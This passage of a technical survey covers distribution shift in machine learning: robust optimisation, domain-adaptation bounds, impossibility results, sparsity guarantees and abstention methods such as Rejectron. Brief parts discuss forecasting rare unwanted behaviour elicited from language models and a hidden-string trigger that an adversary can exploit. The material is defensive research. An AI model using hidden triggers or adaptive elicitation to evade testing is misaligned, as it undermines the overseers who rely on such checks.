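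In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolate from a small set of queries to a much larger one. They measure each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a sampled answer shows the unwanted behaviour, and look at how the highest values grow with the number of queries. Let $p$ be the elicitation probability that one query in $n$ exceeds. They assume that $-\ln p$ shrinks by a constant factor each time $n$ grows tenfold. Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability above one in 10,000. Then $-\ln p$ has fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. Two more tenfold increases in $n$ bring it to 4.1, so the worst of 100,000 queries should produce the behaviour about 1.7% of the time.

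When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000 attempts at misuse, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. But the method assumes that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution, so it covers a larger number of queries but not different kinds. Jones and colleagues point out that real attackers may adapt their queries to the model.

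The Alignment Research Center, where Wu and Hilton did their work, aims to avoid sampling the model's behaviour. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) study simple networks with random weights and Gaussian inputs. They use the weights to approximate the distribution of activations layer by layer, calculating its mean, its covariance and measures of how it departs from a bell curve. For networks with 256 units per layer, this was in some cases more than 100 times as accurate as sampling with the same amount of computation. The advantage grew as the event being estimated became rarer.

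The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes the larger plan, which is to extend such estimators to trained models, estimate the probability of catastrophic failure, and train the model to reduce that probability. The Center's rule for these estimators is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles behaviour already seen. But they still need a description of the input distribution, and nobody has one for the requests people send to a chatbot. The Center now regards this problem as a set of well-defined technical questions, but has spent little time on them. It also has no general way yet to identify the structure that training adds to a network.

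An estimated failure rate, like a measured one, refers to a particular distribution, so the bounds on shift still apply. Wu and Hilton suggest choosing a distribution wide enough to give every possible deployment input some probability. The density ratio is then finite but may be huge. If deployment could make some inputs a trillion times as likely, guaranteeing an error below 1% would require a failure rate below $10^{-14}$ on the wide distribution.

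### One sample for many environments

If a tester can list the possible target environments in advance, one set of tests may be enough for all of them. *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, 2026) studies how many tests it takes to estimate a model's error to within $\varepsilon$ in each of $m$ environments with known distributions $P_1,\dots,P_m$. If the environments have no inputs in common, the number is at least of order $m/\varepsilon^2$, as if each needed its own test set.

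If they overlap, the tester can draw every test from one common distribution $R$ and reweight the results for each environment by the density ratio $P_i/R$. Large ratios make the reweighted average noisy. The relevant measure is the $\chi^2$-divergence, which is the average of $(P_i/R-1)^2$ under $R$. Let $V$ be the largest of these divergences under the best choice of $R$. Then a number of tests of order

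$$\frac{(1+V)\log(m/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

is enough for all the estimates to hold at once with probability at least $1-\delta$. Suppose there are 1,000 environments, each of which draws evenly from a different half of the same inputs, so that $V$ is at most 1. For estimates within 5 percentage points at 95% confidence, and ignoring constants, the formula gives about 8,000 tests, compared with 400,000 for 1,000 environments that have nothing in common.

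Wu, Sima and Szpankowski also prove that so few queries are not enough to support worst-case claims about a model that testers can only query. If a program takes 64-bit inputs, testers cannot reliably distinguish a flawless version from one that fails on three inputs, even with 1.5 billion billion queries, because a very small circuit can hide the three failures anywhere. Testers would need to know more about how the model works.

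### Training against a set of distributions

Distributionally robust optimisation brings the worst case into training. It picks the classifier with the lowest worst-case risk over a set $F$ of distributions around the source:

$$\min_h\;\sup_{Q\in F}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\,[\ell(h,x,y)].$$

In practice the training sample stands in for the source. The protection depends on what $F$ contains.

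| Version | Distributions in the set | Inputs the source never produces |
|---|---|---|
| $f$-divergence | Reweightings of the source within a chosen divergence | Excluded |
| Wasserstein | Distributions reachable by moving inputs a small average distance | Included if near source inputs |
| Group | Mixtures of named groups in any proportions | Excluded |
| Bitrate-constrained | Reweightings with a short description | Excluded |

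An $f$-divergence is the average, under the source, of a convex function $f$ of the density ratio. Examples include relative entropy and $\chi^2$-divergence. One limiting case allows any density ratio up to $1/\alpha$. The worst-case risk is then the average loss on the worst fraction $\alpha$ of the data, called the conditional value at risk (CVaR). If $\alpha=2\%$, the ratio can reach 50, and a classifier with 1% error has a worst-case error of 50%, because its errors make up half of the worst 2% of the data.

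In *Rademacher Complexity for Distributionally Robust Learning*, Zhou and Liu (2026) show that, for a loss between 0 and 1 and a $\chi^2$-divergence of at most $v$, the worst-case risk is at most $\sqrt{(1+v)\,L_D(h)}$, where $L_D(h)$ is the average loss. A 1% error therefore cannot reach 50% until $v$ is at least 24. They also show that the learner's excess worst-case risk shrinks at least as fast as $n^{-1/4}$ in this case. At that rate, halving the excess takes 16 times as much data, compared with four times at the usual rate of $n^{-1/2}$.

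Wasserstein distance is the least average distance that inputs must move to turn one distribution into another. A Wasserstein ball around the source can therefore include distributions of photographs with a yellow corner, which no reweighting of the source can produce. But small movements can greatly raise the error in high dimensions. The earlier classifier of 3,072 Gaussian numbers errs whenever the first number exceeds 2.33, which happens 1% of the time. An adversary can raise its error to 50% by moving every input whose first number lies between 0 and 2.33 just across the boundary. The average movement over all inputs is only 0.77, while a typical input has a length of 55.

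Group versions limit the adversary to changing the proportions of groups the designer has named, such as photographs taken by day and by night. The worst mixture consists entirely of the group with the highest risk, so training minimises that group's risk. The method requires a group label for every training example and offers no guarantee for groups the designer has not named.

### Too large, or the wrong shape

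Critics object that $f$-divergence balls contain many distributions that would never occur. In *Bitrate-Constrained DRO*, Setlur, Dennis and colleagues (2023) cite a 2018 result by Hu and colleagues that, when the loss counts errors, training against the worst distribution in such a ball yields the classifier with the fewest training errors. For relative entropy, the two-outcome inequality shows why. The worst distribution makes all errors more likely by the same factor, so the worst-case error depends only on the ordinary error and rises with it, and the same classifier minimises both.

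With smoother losses, the adversary puts weight on the examples with the highest loss, which may be mislabelled. Suppose 200 of 10,000 training photographs have wrong labels, and a classifier identifies every animal correctly. With $\alpha=2\%$, CVaR measures its loss on those 200 photographs alone, and training can lower that loss only by making the classifier give wrong answers. A large network that already fits every training example, by contrast, has almost no loss left to reweight. Setlur and colleagues use heavy regularisation and early stopping to prevent this.

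One response is to use a smaller ball. Zhou and Liu study a family of divergences with an exponent $k$, and for a fixed radius the ball shrinks as $k$ grows. With enough data, the robust learner's average loss then approaches the best possible, but the smaller ball protects against fewer shifts.

Setlur and colleagues assume that real shifts follow simple properties, such as background or brightness. They instead change the shape of the set by limiting how many bits it takes to describe the adversary's reweighting relative to a prior fixed before seeing the data. Singling out the 200 photographs with wrong labels would take about 1,400 bits, whereas choosing one property from a list of 1,000 takes 10. In their experiments, this method matched group training without using group labels and was much less sensitive to wrong labels than methods that upweight any example with a high loss.

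This bit budget limits how complex the reweighting can be, but the shift can still be large. If night photographs make up 1% of the source, the adversary could select them with a 10-bit description and raise their share to 100%, a shift of 6.6 bits in relative entropy. "Photographs with a yellow corner" is also a short description, but if every training photograph has a red corner, the adversary has no such photographs to upweight.

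## Assumptions under which accuracy carries over to new data

Reweighting photographs with red corners cannot prepare a classifier for photographs with yellow corners, so protecting it against this shift requires an assumption about what the source and target have in common. The classifier $c$ and the corner-pixel classifier fit the training photographs equally well. Aaronson and colleagues describe them as the rules "cat" and "cat XOR yellow", where XOR means that exactly one of the two statements is true. A neural network can represent either rule about as easily as the other.

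They connect the example to a riddle that the philosopher Nelson Goodman posed in 1946. An object is "grue" if it is green until 2030 and blue afterwards. Every emerald observed so far supports "emeralds are grue" as well as "emeralds are green". Simplicity, the usual reason for preferring "green", depends on the language. Defining "green" does not require a date in ours, but it would in a language whose basic words were "grue" and "bleen" (blue until 2030 and green afterwards). In the same way, a network could encode its inputs so that "cat XOR yellow" was simple and "cat" was complicated. So even when both distributions, the sample and the class of classifiers are fixed, whether transfer succeeds depends on which rules the learner tends to choose by default.

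### The discrepancy bound

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, assume that the source and the target look alike to the classifiers in a class $H$. They measure the likeness by how often two classifiers disagree. The discrepancy is

$$d(D,Q)=2\sup_{g,g'\in H}\Bigl|\Pr_D[g\neq g']-\Pr_Q[g\neq g']\Bigr|.$$

They also assume that some classifier $h^*$ in the class does well on both distributions. Its combined error is

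$$\lambda=\min_{g\in H}\,[L_D(g)+L_Q(g)]=L_D(h^*)+L_Q(h^*).$$

The bound takes three steps. If a classifier $h$ gets a target input wrong, then either $h^*$ gets it wrong too or the two disagree, so $L_Q(h)\le L_Q(h^*)+\Pr_Q[h\neq h^*]$. Moving the disagreement from the target to the source costs at most half the discrepancy. And on the source, $h$ and $h^*$ can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so $\Pr_D[h\neq h^*]\le L_D(h)+L_D(h^*)$. Adding up,

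$$L_Q(h)\le L_D(h)+\tfrac12 d(D,Q)+\lambda.$$

A learner can estimate the source error from labelled source data and the discrepancy from unlabelled data. To estimate the discrepancy, it looks for a pair of classifiers whose disagreements serve as the best detector of which distribution an input came from. Half the discrepancy is one minus the sum of the detector's error rates on the two samples. Half the discrepancy is therefore 10 percentage points if the best detector misjudges 45% of the inputs from each distribution, and 60 points if it misjudges 20%. Finding the best detector is computationally intractable for most classes, and a poor detector makes the discrepancy look smaller than it is. The estimate also needs a lot of data. For a class of VC dimension 10, the allowance for sampling error at 95% confidence is 57 points with 10,000 unlabelled inputs from each distribution and 7 points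 with a million.

The third term, $\lambda$, contains the target error of $h^*$, so nobody can estimate it without target labels. Ben-David and colleagues expect it to be small in the problems where adaptation makes sense.

Suppose the class contains both $c$ and the corner-pixel classifier. These two never disagree on the source and always disagree on photographs with a yellow corner, so half the discrepancy is 100 points. Since $c$ has a 1% error on both distributions, $\lambda$ is at most 2%, and the bound for either classifier is as high as 103%. This is close to the corner-pixel classifier's target error of 99%, but useless for $c$. If the class excludes every rule that uses the corner pixel, and nothing else about the photographs changes between source and target, the discrepancy is zero and the bound for $c$ is 3%. Aaronson and colleagues object that a small discrepancy is virtually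 never realistic in the cases people care about, since one irrelevant pixel can maximise it.

### When the labels stay the same and every learner fails

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proved that keeping the correct label of each input unchanged cannot make up for either a large discrepancy or a large $\lambda$.

One of their examples uses 2,000 evenly spaced points on a line and classifiers that output "yes" below some cut-off. The source produces the odd-numbered points, all labelled "no", and the target produces the even-numbered ones. Any interval contains almost the same share of each, so half the discrepancy is only 0.1 points. No point occurs in both distributions, so no point's label can change between them. But the learner receives the same data whether the target labels are all "no" or all "yes". Each of its predictions on the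 target is right in one case and wrong in the other, so its target error rates in the two cases add up to 100%, and at least one is 50% or more. The two cases differ in $\lambda$, which is 0 if the target labels are "no" and about 1 if they are "yes".

A small $\lambda$ is not enough either. Suppose the source inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 100, with the label "yes" up to 85, "no" from 85 to 95, and "yes" again from 95. The target inputs all lie between 95 and 100. The best cut-off on the source is 85, with an error of 5%. If the target labels are "yes", this cut-off is wrong on every target input, while a learner that gives more weight to source examples resembling the target would move the cut-off to 100 and be right on every target input. If the target labels are "no", the results are reversed. If source and target points alternate above 95, as in the first example, every point keeps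 its label in both cases. Here $\lambda$ never exceeds 10%, but half the discrepancy is 95 points.

Reweighting by density ratio can therefore greatly improve a classifier or greatly harm it, and it may be impossible to tell which from the available data. Guarantees based on density ratios avoid this problem by requiring the source to produce the target's inputs reasonably often. In these examples the source never produces them, so the weight ratio is zero.

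### Matched features and lost accuracy

The discrepancy bound inspired a popular training method. One network turns inputs into features, and a second is trained to distinguish source features from target features. The first network is trained to increase the second's error, while a classifier on top of the features learns from labelled source data. If training succeeds, the source error and the discrepancy between source and target features are both small.

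Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, give an example where matching the features makes things worse. Source inputs lie between $-1$ and 0, target inputs lie between 1 and 2, and the correct answer is "yes" between $-\tfrac12$ and $\tfrac32$, so a single rule can be perfect on both. If the feature network adds 1 to every source input and subtracts 1 from every target input, the two sets of features match perfectly, both spread evenly between 0 and 1. But the upper half now means "yes" in the source and "no" in the target, and the lower half means the reverse, so any classifier on these features is wrong in exactly one of the two distributions at every point. A source error of 1% then implies a target error of 99%. The discrepancy bound still holds, because the feature network has raised $\lambda$ from 0 to 1. Detecting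 this increase would require target labels, which are not available during training.

Matching also fails when class proportions differ. If the features match exactly, a classifier must label the same fraction of source and target photographs as cats. So if half of the source photographs show cats but only a quarter of the target photographs do, the two error rates must sum to at least 25%. *Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment* (2019) illustrates this with a classifier that is perfect on the source and at most 75% accurate on the target. Zhao and colleagues' general theorem also covers imperfect matching, but for these proportions and a perfect match, it gives a lower bound of only 2.4% on the sum of the error rates.

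Their experiments with handwritten digits and photographed house numbers fit the theory. In four adaptation tasks between datasets with different proportions of each digit, target accuracy rose quickly for fewer than ten iterations and then slowly fell, while source accuracy kept rising.

Zhao and colleagues also prove an upper bound that replaces $\lambda$ with the difference between the source's and the target's true labels. This difference is zero when labels do not change. The bound is still consistent with the example of odd and even points, because it requires the true labelling rule to belong to the class, a condition missing from the printed theorem. A class that can label odd points "no" and even points "yes" can also tell source from target perfectly, so its discrepancy is as large as possible.

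A weaker requirement is that the source features cover the target features, even if their frequencies differ. *Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment* proposes a training objective based on this requirement, and *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) derives a bound based on coverage. This bound also includes a term for information that the feature network discards, because a network can match two distributions by discarding details it needs for classification, such as those that distinguish cats from dogs.

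### Rules that use few features

Aaronson and colleagues drop the requirement that source and target look alike as a whole. They assume that the true rule $f$ depends on at most $k$ of the input's $n$ features, and that the learner considers only rules with the same limit. Let $d$ be the VC dimension of the allowed rules on any fixed set of $k$ features. Up to constants and a logarithm of $1/(\delta\varepsilon)$, a sample of

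$$\frac{d+k\log n}{\varepsilon}$$

examples is enough. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every allowed rule $h$ that fits the sample then has an error of at most $\varepsilon$ on every target that agrees with the source on the features used by $h$ or by $f$. All other features may change arbitrarily.

In the proof, whether $h$ and $f$ disagree on an input depends only on the features that at least one of them uses. If those features have the same joint distribution in source and target, a disagreement is equally likely in both, so the ordinary same-distribution bound carries over. The term $k\log n$ is there because we don't know which features matter. There are at most $n^k$ ways to choose them, and combining that many classes raises the VC dimension to at most $4d+10k\ln n$. For ten features out of 3,072, $10k\ln n$ is about 800, and with a thousand times as many features to choose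 from it is only about 1,500.

A learned rule can fail on the target even when the source and target agree on the features that $f$ uses. Suppose $f$ returns the first feature, and the second feature is always 0 in training. The rule "first XOR second" then fits every training example. If the second feature is always 1 in the target, this rule is always wrong, even though the distribution of the first feature has not changed. A limit of $k=1$ would exclude the rule, but with $k=2$ the theorem only guarantees that it transfers to targets where the second feature stays at 0.

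A shortcut that is as sparse as the true function $f$ can still fail in the target. Suppose that in the source every cat and no dog lies on a sofa, while in the target half the cats and half the dogs do. If half the animals in each distribution are cats, the shares of cats and sofas are the same in both, but using "sofa" to predict "cat" is wrong half the time in the target. The theorem does not apply, because the two features no longer occur together as they did in the source. A user with unlabelled target data can check whether the source and target agree on the features that $h$ uses, but the theorem also requires agreement on the features that $f$ uses, which nobody knows in advance.

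Sparsity also depends on what counts as a feature. "Cat" may be a single feature to a person, but it depends on thousands of pixels. Aaronson and colleagues therefore prove a second version for rules that first project the input onto $k$ directions, which may combine all the original features. Source and target then need to agree only on the projections that $h$ and $f$ use, which span at most $2k$ dimensions. This version doesn't depend on a particular coordinate system, but it requires more data. A linear classifier uses only one direction, yet linear classifiers through the origin in $n$ dimensions have VC dimension $n$, so the amount of data needed grows in proportion to $n$ rather than $\log n$. The rule applied after the projection must also be fairly simple. If it alternates between "yes" and "no" on successive unit intervals, changing the direction alone can produce any labelling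 of any number of suitably placed points, so the VC dimension is infinite.

### When no rule is perfect

With noisy labels, or a true rule outside the class, $\lambda$ returns. Let $\mathrm{opt}$ be the lowest source error in the class, and let $r$ be a lower bound on the weight ratio, computed only on the features that $h$ and $h^*$ use. Aaronson and colleagues prove that the rule with the fewest training errors satisfies

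$$L_Q(h)\le\frac{\mathrm{opt}+\lambda}{r}+\varepsilon,$$

given a sample that grows as $1/(r\varepsilon)^2$. If $\mathrm{opt}$ is 1% and $\lambda$ is 2%, the bound is about 3% when the relevant features agree exactly and 6% when $r$ is one half. Without any shift, the ordinary guarantee would be about 1%.

Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, asks whether the extra $\mathrm{opt}$ is necessary and shows that it is not. The new benchmark, shift multiaccuracy error, is

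$$M(h)=\sup_{f\in H}\bigl(\Pr_Q[h\neq f]-L_D(f)\bigr).$$

If $M(h)$ is near zero, $h$ disagrees with each classifier on the target about as often as that classifier errs on the source, or less. For any $f$, the target error of $h$ is at most $\Pr_Q[h\neq f]+L_Q(f)$, and therefore at most $M(h)+L_D(f)+L_Q(f)$. Choosing $f=h^*$ gives

$$L_Q(h)\le M(h)+\lambda.$$

A learner can minimise the benchmark directly because computing it requires only source labels and unlabelled target inputs. Standard algorithms for multiaccuracy, a notion from fairness research, can reduce $M(h)$ to a discrepancy term plus $\varepsilon$.

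A classifier with a better guarantee can still be less accurate. If there is no shift and 10% of labels are flipped at random, the best classifier has an error of 10%, and the older bound guarantees at most 30%. A predictor that randomly flips 10% of this classifier's answers has $M(h)=0$, because its answers follow the same distribution as the labels. Its error is guaranteed to be at most 20%, but is actually 18%, which is higher than the best classifier's 10%.

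Stavropoulos keeps $\lambda$ because the impossibility theorems make some such term unavoidable. Adjusting the training data does not remove the need for it either, because reweighting the source to shrink the discrepancy can raise $\lambda$ by any amount, and the learner cannot observe the increase.

### Learning from several environments

Training data from more than one source, or environment, can reveal which features are unreliable. Invariant risk minimisation, which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, is a method for learning features for which the same classifier is optimal in every training environment. They tested it on coloured digits whose shape agreed with the label 75% of the time in every environment. Colour agreed with the label 90% of the time in one training environment, 80% in the other and 10% in the test environment. A classifier trained in the ordinary way relied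 on colour and reached 17% accuracy in the test environment, compared with 67% for one trained with invariant risk minimisation.

The method can remove only features whose relation to the label varies across the training environments. If the corner pixel is red in every environment, the rules "cat" and "cat XOR yellow" make the same predictions, so they are equally invariant. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski showed in 2021 that even in a simple linear model the method can fail unless there are more environments than dimensions of unreliable features. With nonlinear features, it can fail on any target that differs enough from the training environments. The same year, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz reported that carefully tuned ordinary training performed about as well as the specialised methods on standard benchmarks.

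*Beyond Discrepancy* (Bhattacharjee, Rittler and Chaudhuri, 2026) still assumes a shared feature projection that the learner does not know, but gives the learner some target data. It proves that knowing such a projection exists can greatly reduce the number of target examples needed for high accuracy. The reduction depends on a new complexity measure, the distance dimension, which the paper bounds for linear maps and neural networks. This is a stronger kind of result than a discrepancy bound, which limits the target error by a quantity that may be large.

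A designer who can name the likely changes does not need to infer them from several environments. *Transformation-Invariant Learning and Theoretical Guarantees for OOD Generalization* (Montasser, Shao and Abbe) describes each possible target as the source with one transformation, such as a rotation, applied to every input. The learner applies every transformation to its training examples and picks the classifier with the lowest worst-case error. If repainting the corner is one of the transformations, the learner can reject the corner-pixel classifier, because it gets 99% of the repainted training photographs wrong.

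This protection can require little extra data. The sample size depends on the VC dimension of the classifiers combined with the transformations. For linear transformations and classifiers that start with an unrestricted linear map, as many neural networks do, the combination has no higher VC dimension than the classifiers alone, because a rotation followed by a linear map is another linear map. The guarantee is weaker than a low robust risk, because the adversary must choose one transformation for all inputs instead of a perturbation for each. A badly chosen list of transformations can also do harm. If every classifier has a 49% error under one transformation, the worst-case rule may return a classifier with a 49% error under all of them, even though another has a 1% error under the rest.

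### What a few target labels buy

A single labelled photograph with a yellow corner is enough to choose correctly between $c$ and the corner-pixel classifier 99% of the time, which no number of source photographs could do. If a learner has trained 1,000 candidate classifiers on source data, about 2,100 target labels are enough to pick one whose accuracy is within 10 percentage points of the best candidate's, with 95% confidence and no assumption about the shift.

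Target labels can also join the training data. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues consider a spam filter trained on many users' mail and adapted to a new user who has marked a few messages. The learner minimises $\alpha$ times the target error plus $1-\alpha$ times the source error. This weighted error differs from the true target error by at most

$$(1-\alpha)\bigl(\tfrac12 d(D,Q)+\lambda\bigr).$$

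A larger $\alpha$ reduces this bias but makes the result depend more on a few noisy examples. The best value depends on the discrepancy, the two sample sizes and the complexity of the class. In the paper's experiments on classifying review sentiment, intermediate values did better than using only source data, only target data, or equal weights for all examples.

The discrepancy bound can greatly understate the value of source data. Suppose target inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the true cut-off is one half, and source inputs become rarer towards the cut-off, with density $4\,|x-\tfrac12|$. Half the discrepancy is then 25 percentage points, so the bound never falls below 25%, however many source labels the learner has. But a cut-off that is off by $t$ has a target error of $t$ and a source error of $2t^2$, so the target error goes to zero as the source error does, though more slowly.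 By the strip-counting argument, reaching a target error of 1% with 95% confidence takes 369 target examples or 18,400 source examples. Reaching 0.1% takes 3,700 target examples or 1.8 million source examples.

Hanneke and Kpotufe made this relation precise in 2019 with the transfer exponent $\rho$. It is a power such that the target error raised to $\rho$ is at most a constant times the source error, where both errors count only the excess over the best classifier. In the example, $\rho=2$. When labels have little noise, and ignoring constants and logarithms, they proved that the best achievable excess error for a class of VC dimension $d$ is

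$$\min\left\{\left(\frac{d}{n_D}\right)^{1/\rho},\ \frac{d}{n_Q}\right\},$$

where $n_D$ and $n_Q$ are the numbers of labelled source and target examples. With $\rho=2$ and $d=10$, a million source labels are worth about 3,200 target labels. Once a learner has more target labels than that, the source data hardly help. When $\rho=1$, a source label is worth as much as a target label, up to a constant. A learner can come close to this rate without knowing $\rho$.

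Data from the target distribution are not always the best data to train on. Pérez-Guijarro (2025), in *Limitations of Using Identical Distributions for Training and Testing*, proves this for learners that run in polynomial time, assuming that one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert) exist. In the proof, a secret key determines every label, and the labels of a few special inputs encode the key. Random target inputs almost never include the special ones, and no efficient learner can work out the key from the rest. A learner trained only on the special inputs can easily recover it. This advantage disappears if computing time is unlimited, and Pérez-Guijarro leaves open whether more natural examples exist.

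### Does source accuracy predict target accuracy?

Since $c$ and the corner-pixel classifier have the same source accuracy, source accuracy alone does not determine target accuracy across all classifiers. It may still predict target accuracy for the models that people train in practice. In 2019 Recht and colleagues collected new test images for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. But models that did better on the old images generally did better on the new ones too, and a gain of one point on the old images went with a gain of more than one point on the new ones.

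In 2021, Miller and colleagues found similar patterns across many models and shifts, which they called "accuracy on the line". When they plotted each model's rescaled accuracy on the shifted data against its rescaled accuracy on the original data, the points lay close to a straight line. The exceptions included some kinds of image corruption and a dataset of tissue slides from different hospitals.

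In 2024 Sanyal and colleagues showed that noisy labels combined with many irrelevant features can reverse the relation between source and target accuracy, so that models with higher source accuracy have lower target accuracy, and that more data may not help. A large model can use irrelevant features to memorise noisy labels, which does no harm until those features change. In 2025 Salaudeen and colleagues argued that many benchmarks show accuracy on the line only because their shifts leave harmful shortcuts intact. Such benchmarks cannot show the benefit of a method that removes shortcuts.

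Aaronson and colleagues studied the role of sparsity using US census data from 2024. They trained logistic regression on 81,451 Californians to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, and tested it on 58,797 Texans. The data had 711 columns, of which only 287 belonged to the features normally used for this task. A penalty on the coefficients controlled how many columns the model used. The accuracies in the table weight people above and below the income threshold equally.

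| Columns used | Accuracy on held-out Californians | Accuracy on Texans |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.5% | 81.7% |
| 52 | 86.7% | 86.1% |
| 102 | 87.5% | 86.8% |
| 311 | 87.7% | 86.5% |
| 604 | 87.7% | 85.4% |
| 702 | 87.6% | 77.3% |

Up to about 100 columns, the two accuracies rise together. Beyond that, accuracy on the Californian data barely changes, while accuracy on the Texan data falls by more than nine points. A developer could not have detected this drop using held-out data from California, because the largest model's accuracy there is within 0.2 points of the best.

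The drop begins roughly when the model starts using columns whose distributions differ more between the two states. This fits the sparsity theorem but does not test it, because Aaronson and colleagues compared columns one at a time and the theorem concerns the columns' joint distribution. How they coded the data may also account for part of the drop. Categories that occur only in California became columns of zeros for Texas, and the model ignored categories that occur only in Texas.

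## Testing for shift and declining to answer

The developer of the Californian income model could have used unlabelled records from Texas to detect that some columns had changed. A learner that is allowed to abstain can decline to answer when it detects such a difference. It then needs no assumption about which inputs the target contains, but the correct rule must still belong to its class and be the same in source and target.

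Thresholds are the simplest case. After 369 examples, a learner can be 95% confident that the gap between the largest "yes" example and the smallest "no" example has a source probability of at most 2%. Every cut-off that fits the sample gives the same answers outside this gap, so a learner that answers only outside it makes no errors on any target distribution. This learner refuses at most 2% of source inputs, but it refuses every target input if they all fall inside the gap.

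Rivest and Sloan studied this standard of no errors and few refusals in 1988. The learner may answer only when its answer is certain to be correct, and Kivinen showed in 1990 that even learning rectangles can then take exponentially many examples. In 2023 Balcan, Hanneke, Pukdee and Sharma extended the idea to attacks and shifted data. Their robustly reliable learner gives a radius with each answer. If the true rule belongs to the class and the attacker moved the input by no more than that radius, the answer is correct, which a smoothing certificate does not guarantee.

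### Refusing individual inputs

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, relaxed the standard by allowing a few errors, and let the learner see unlabelled target inputs before deciding what to refuse. They call the model PQ learning, after their symbols for source and target. From $n$ labelled source examples and $n$ unlabelled target inputs, the learner produces a classifier $h$ and a selector, which accepts a set $A$ of inputs and refuses the rest. If $f$ is the true rule, a PQ learner must with high probability achieve

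$$\Pr_Q[h(x)\neq f(x)\text{ and }x\in A]\le\varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad \Pr_D[x\notin A]\le\varepsilon.$$

The definition limits refusals on the source rather than the target, because if every target input is unfamiliar, the learner may have to refuse them all.

Suppose that the classifier $c$ is always right, that the class contains only $c$ and the corner-pixel classifier, and that half of the target photographs have a yellow corner. Goldwasser and colleagues' algorithm, Rejectron, starts with a classifier that fits the training sample, which could be either of the two. It then searches the class for a second classifier that agrees with the first on every training example but disagrees with it on many target inputs, and it refuses every input on which they differ. Here the second classifier is whichever one Rejectron didn't start with, so Rejectron refuses all the photographs with a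 yellow corner, answers the rest correctly, and refuses nothing from the source.

In general, Rejectron repeats the search until no rival disagrees with $h$ on more than a share $\varepsilon$ of the target inputs, counting only those $h$ still answers. The true rule $f$ is a possible rival, since it agrees with $h$ on all the training examples. So when the search stops, $h$ gives wrong answers on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of the target inputs. Each round refuses more than a share $\varepsilon$ of the target inputs, so there are at most $1/\varepsilon$ rounds. Rejectron never refuses a training example, so with enough data it refuses few new source inputs.

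For a class of VC dimension 10 and a million examples from each distribution, Goldwasser and colleagues guarantee with 95% confidence that Rejectron refuses at most 3.4% of source inputs and misclassifies at most 6.8% of target inputs. Both bounds shrink roughly as $\sqrt{d/n}$, where $d$ is the VC dimension and $n$ is the number of examples from each distribution, compared with $d/n$ for ordinary learning. For some classes, no PQ learner can do better than $\sqrt{d/n}$.

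*Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Kalai and Kanade, 2021) shows how a seemingly simpler method can fail when a feature never varies in training. The method trains a classifier to tell target inputs from source inputs and refuses whatever it identifies as target. Suppose the training inputs are $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$, so the second feature is always zero, and the target also contains $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$. For linear classifiers through the origin, the training labels give no information about the two new points, so the learner should refuse them. Any line through the origin that does not touch these four points has one old point and one new point on each side, so no classifier in the class can separate new from old. Kalai and Kanade's algorithm first splits the inputs by the trained classifier's answer, then looks for differences between source and target within each part.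 Each part contains one old point and one new point, which a line through the origin can separate.

### An adversary who knows the classifier

Goldwasser and colleagues also prove a version for an adversary who knows the training data, the true rule, the classifier and the algorithm, and can replace any of the test inputs with anything. The learner chooses which inputs to refuse only after receiving the altered test set.

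This protects against the hidden string, which no test on source data could find. The class of $c$ and all its hidden-string variants has VC dimension 1, because no photograph can contain two different strings in the same 64 positions. If an attacker writes the string $k$ into every test photograph, $c$ and the variant for $k$ disagree on all of them, so Rejectron refuses them. It would refuse them even if it had started with $c$, because the training data do not show which of the two is right.

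The guarantee applies to the test set as a whole. With 10,000 photographs in each set and 95% confidence, it allows errors on up to 5.4% of the test set. An attacker who altered only 100 photographs could get all of them misclassified, because Rejectron does not use rival classifiers that disagree with the trained one on so few inputs.

The learner also has to wait for a batch of test inputs before choosing the selector. If it fixed the selector in advance, an attacker who found one misclassified input that the selector accepts could submit it repeatedly. Goldwasser and colleagues tried such an attack on a classifier of handwritten lower-case letters, and in a second experiment they mixed capital letters into the test inputs. A simple variant of their algorithm was highly accurate on the letters it accepted, and most of the inputs it refused were the attacker's in the first experiment and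 capitals in the second.

Noisy labels weaken these guarantees. If the best classifier in the class has an error of 1% on both source and target, no learner can guarantee that errors and refusals together stay below about 10%, ignoring constants.

### Refusing a whole dataset

Rejectron relies on a routine that finds the classifier with the fewest errors on any labelled dataset, which is NP-hard even for very simple classes. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, looked for faster methods by giving the learner a coarser choice. In their model, TDS learning, the learner receives the same data but must either reject the entire target or accept it and return a classifier. It has two obligations, each of which it must meet with high probability:

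- If it accepts, the classifier's error on the target is at most $\varepsilon$.
- If the target inputs have the same distribution as the source inputs, it accepts.

If the definition did not require a learner to accept when the distribution is unchanged, a learner could meet it by rejecting everything. The learner is still allowed to reject after the slightest change. A stricter version, tolerant TDS learning, also requires it to accept small changes.

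When half of the target photographs have a yellow corner, a TDS learner whose class contains $c$ and the corner-pixel classifier must reject the whole target, including the photographs with a red corner. If it accepted, at least half of its answers on the yellow-cornered photographs would be wrong under one of the two rules, as with the odd and even points, and its error on the whole target would be at least a quarter. If only one photograph in 1,000 had a yellow corner, the learner could accept, because those photographs would add at most 0.1 percentage points to the error.

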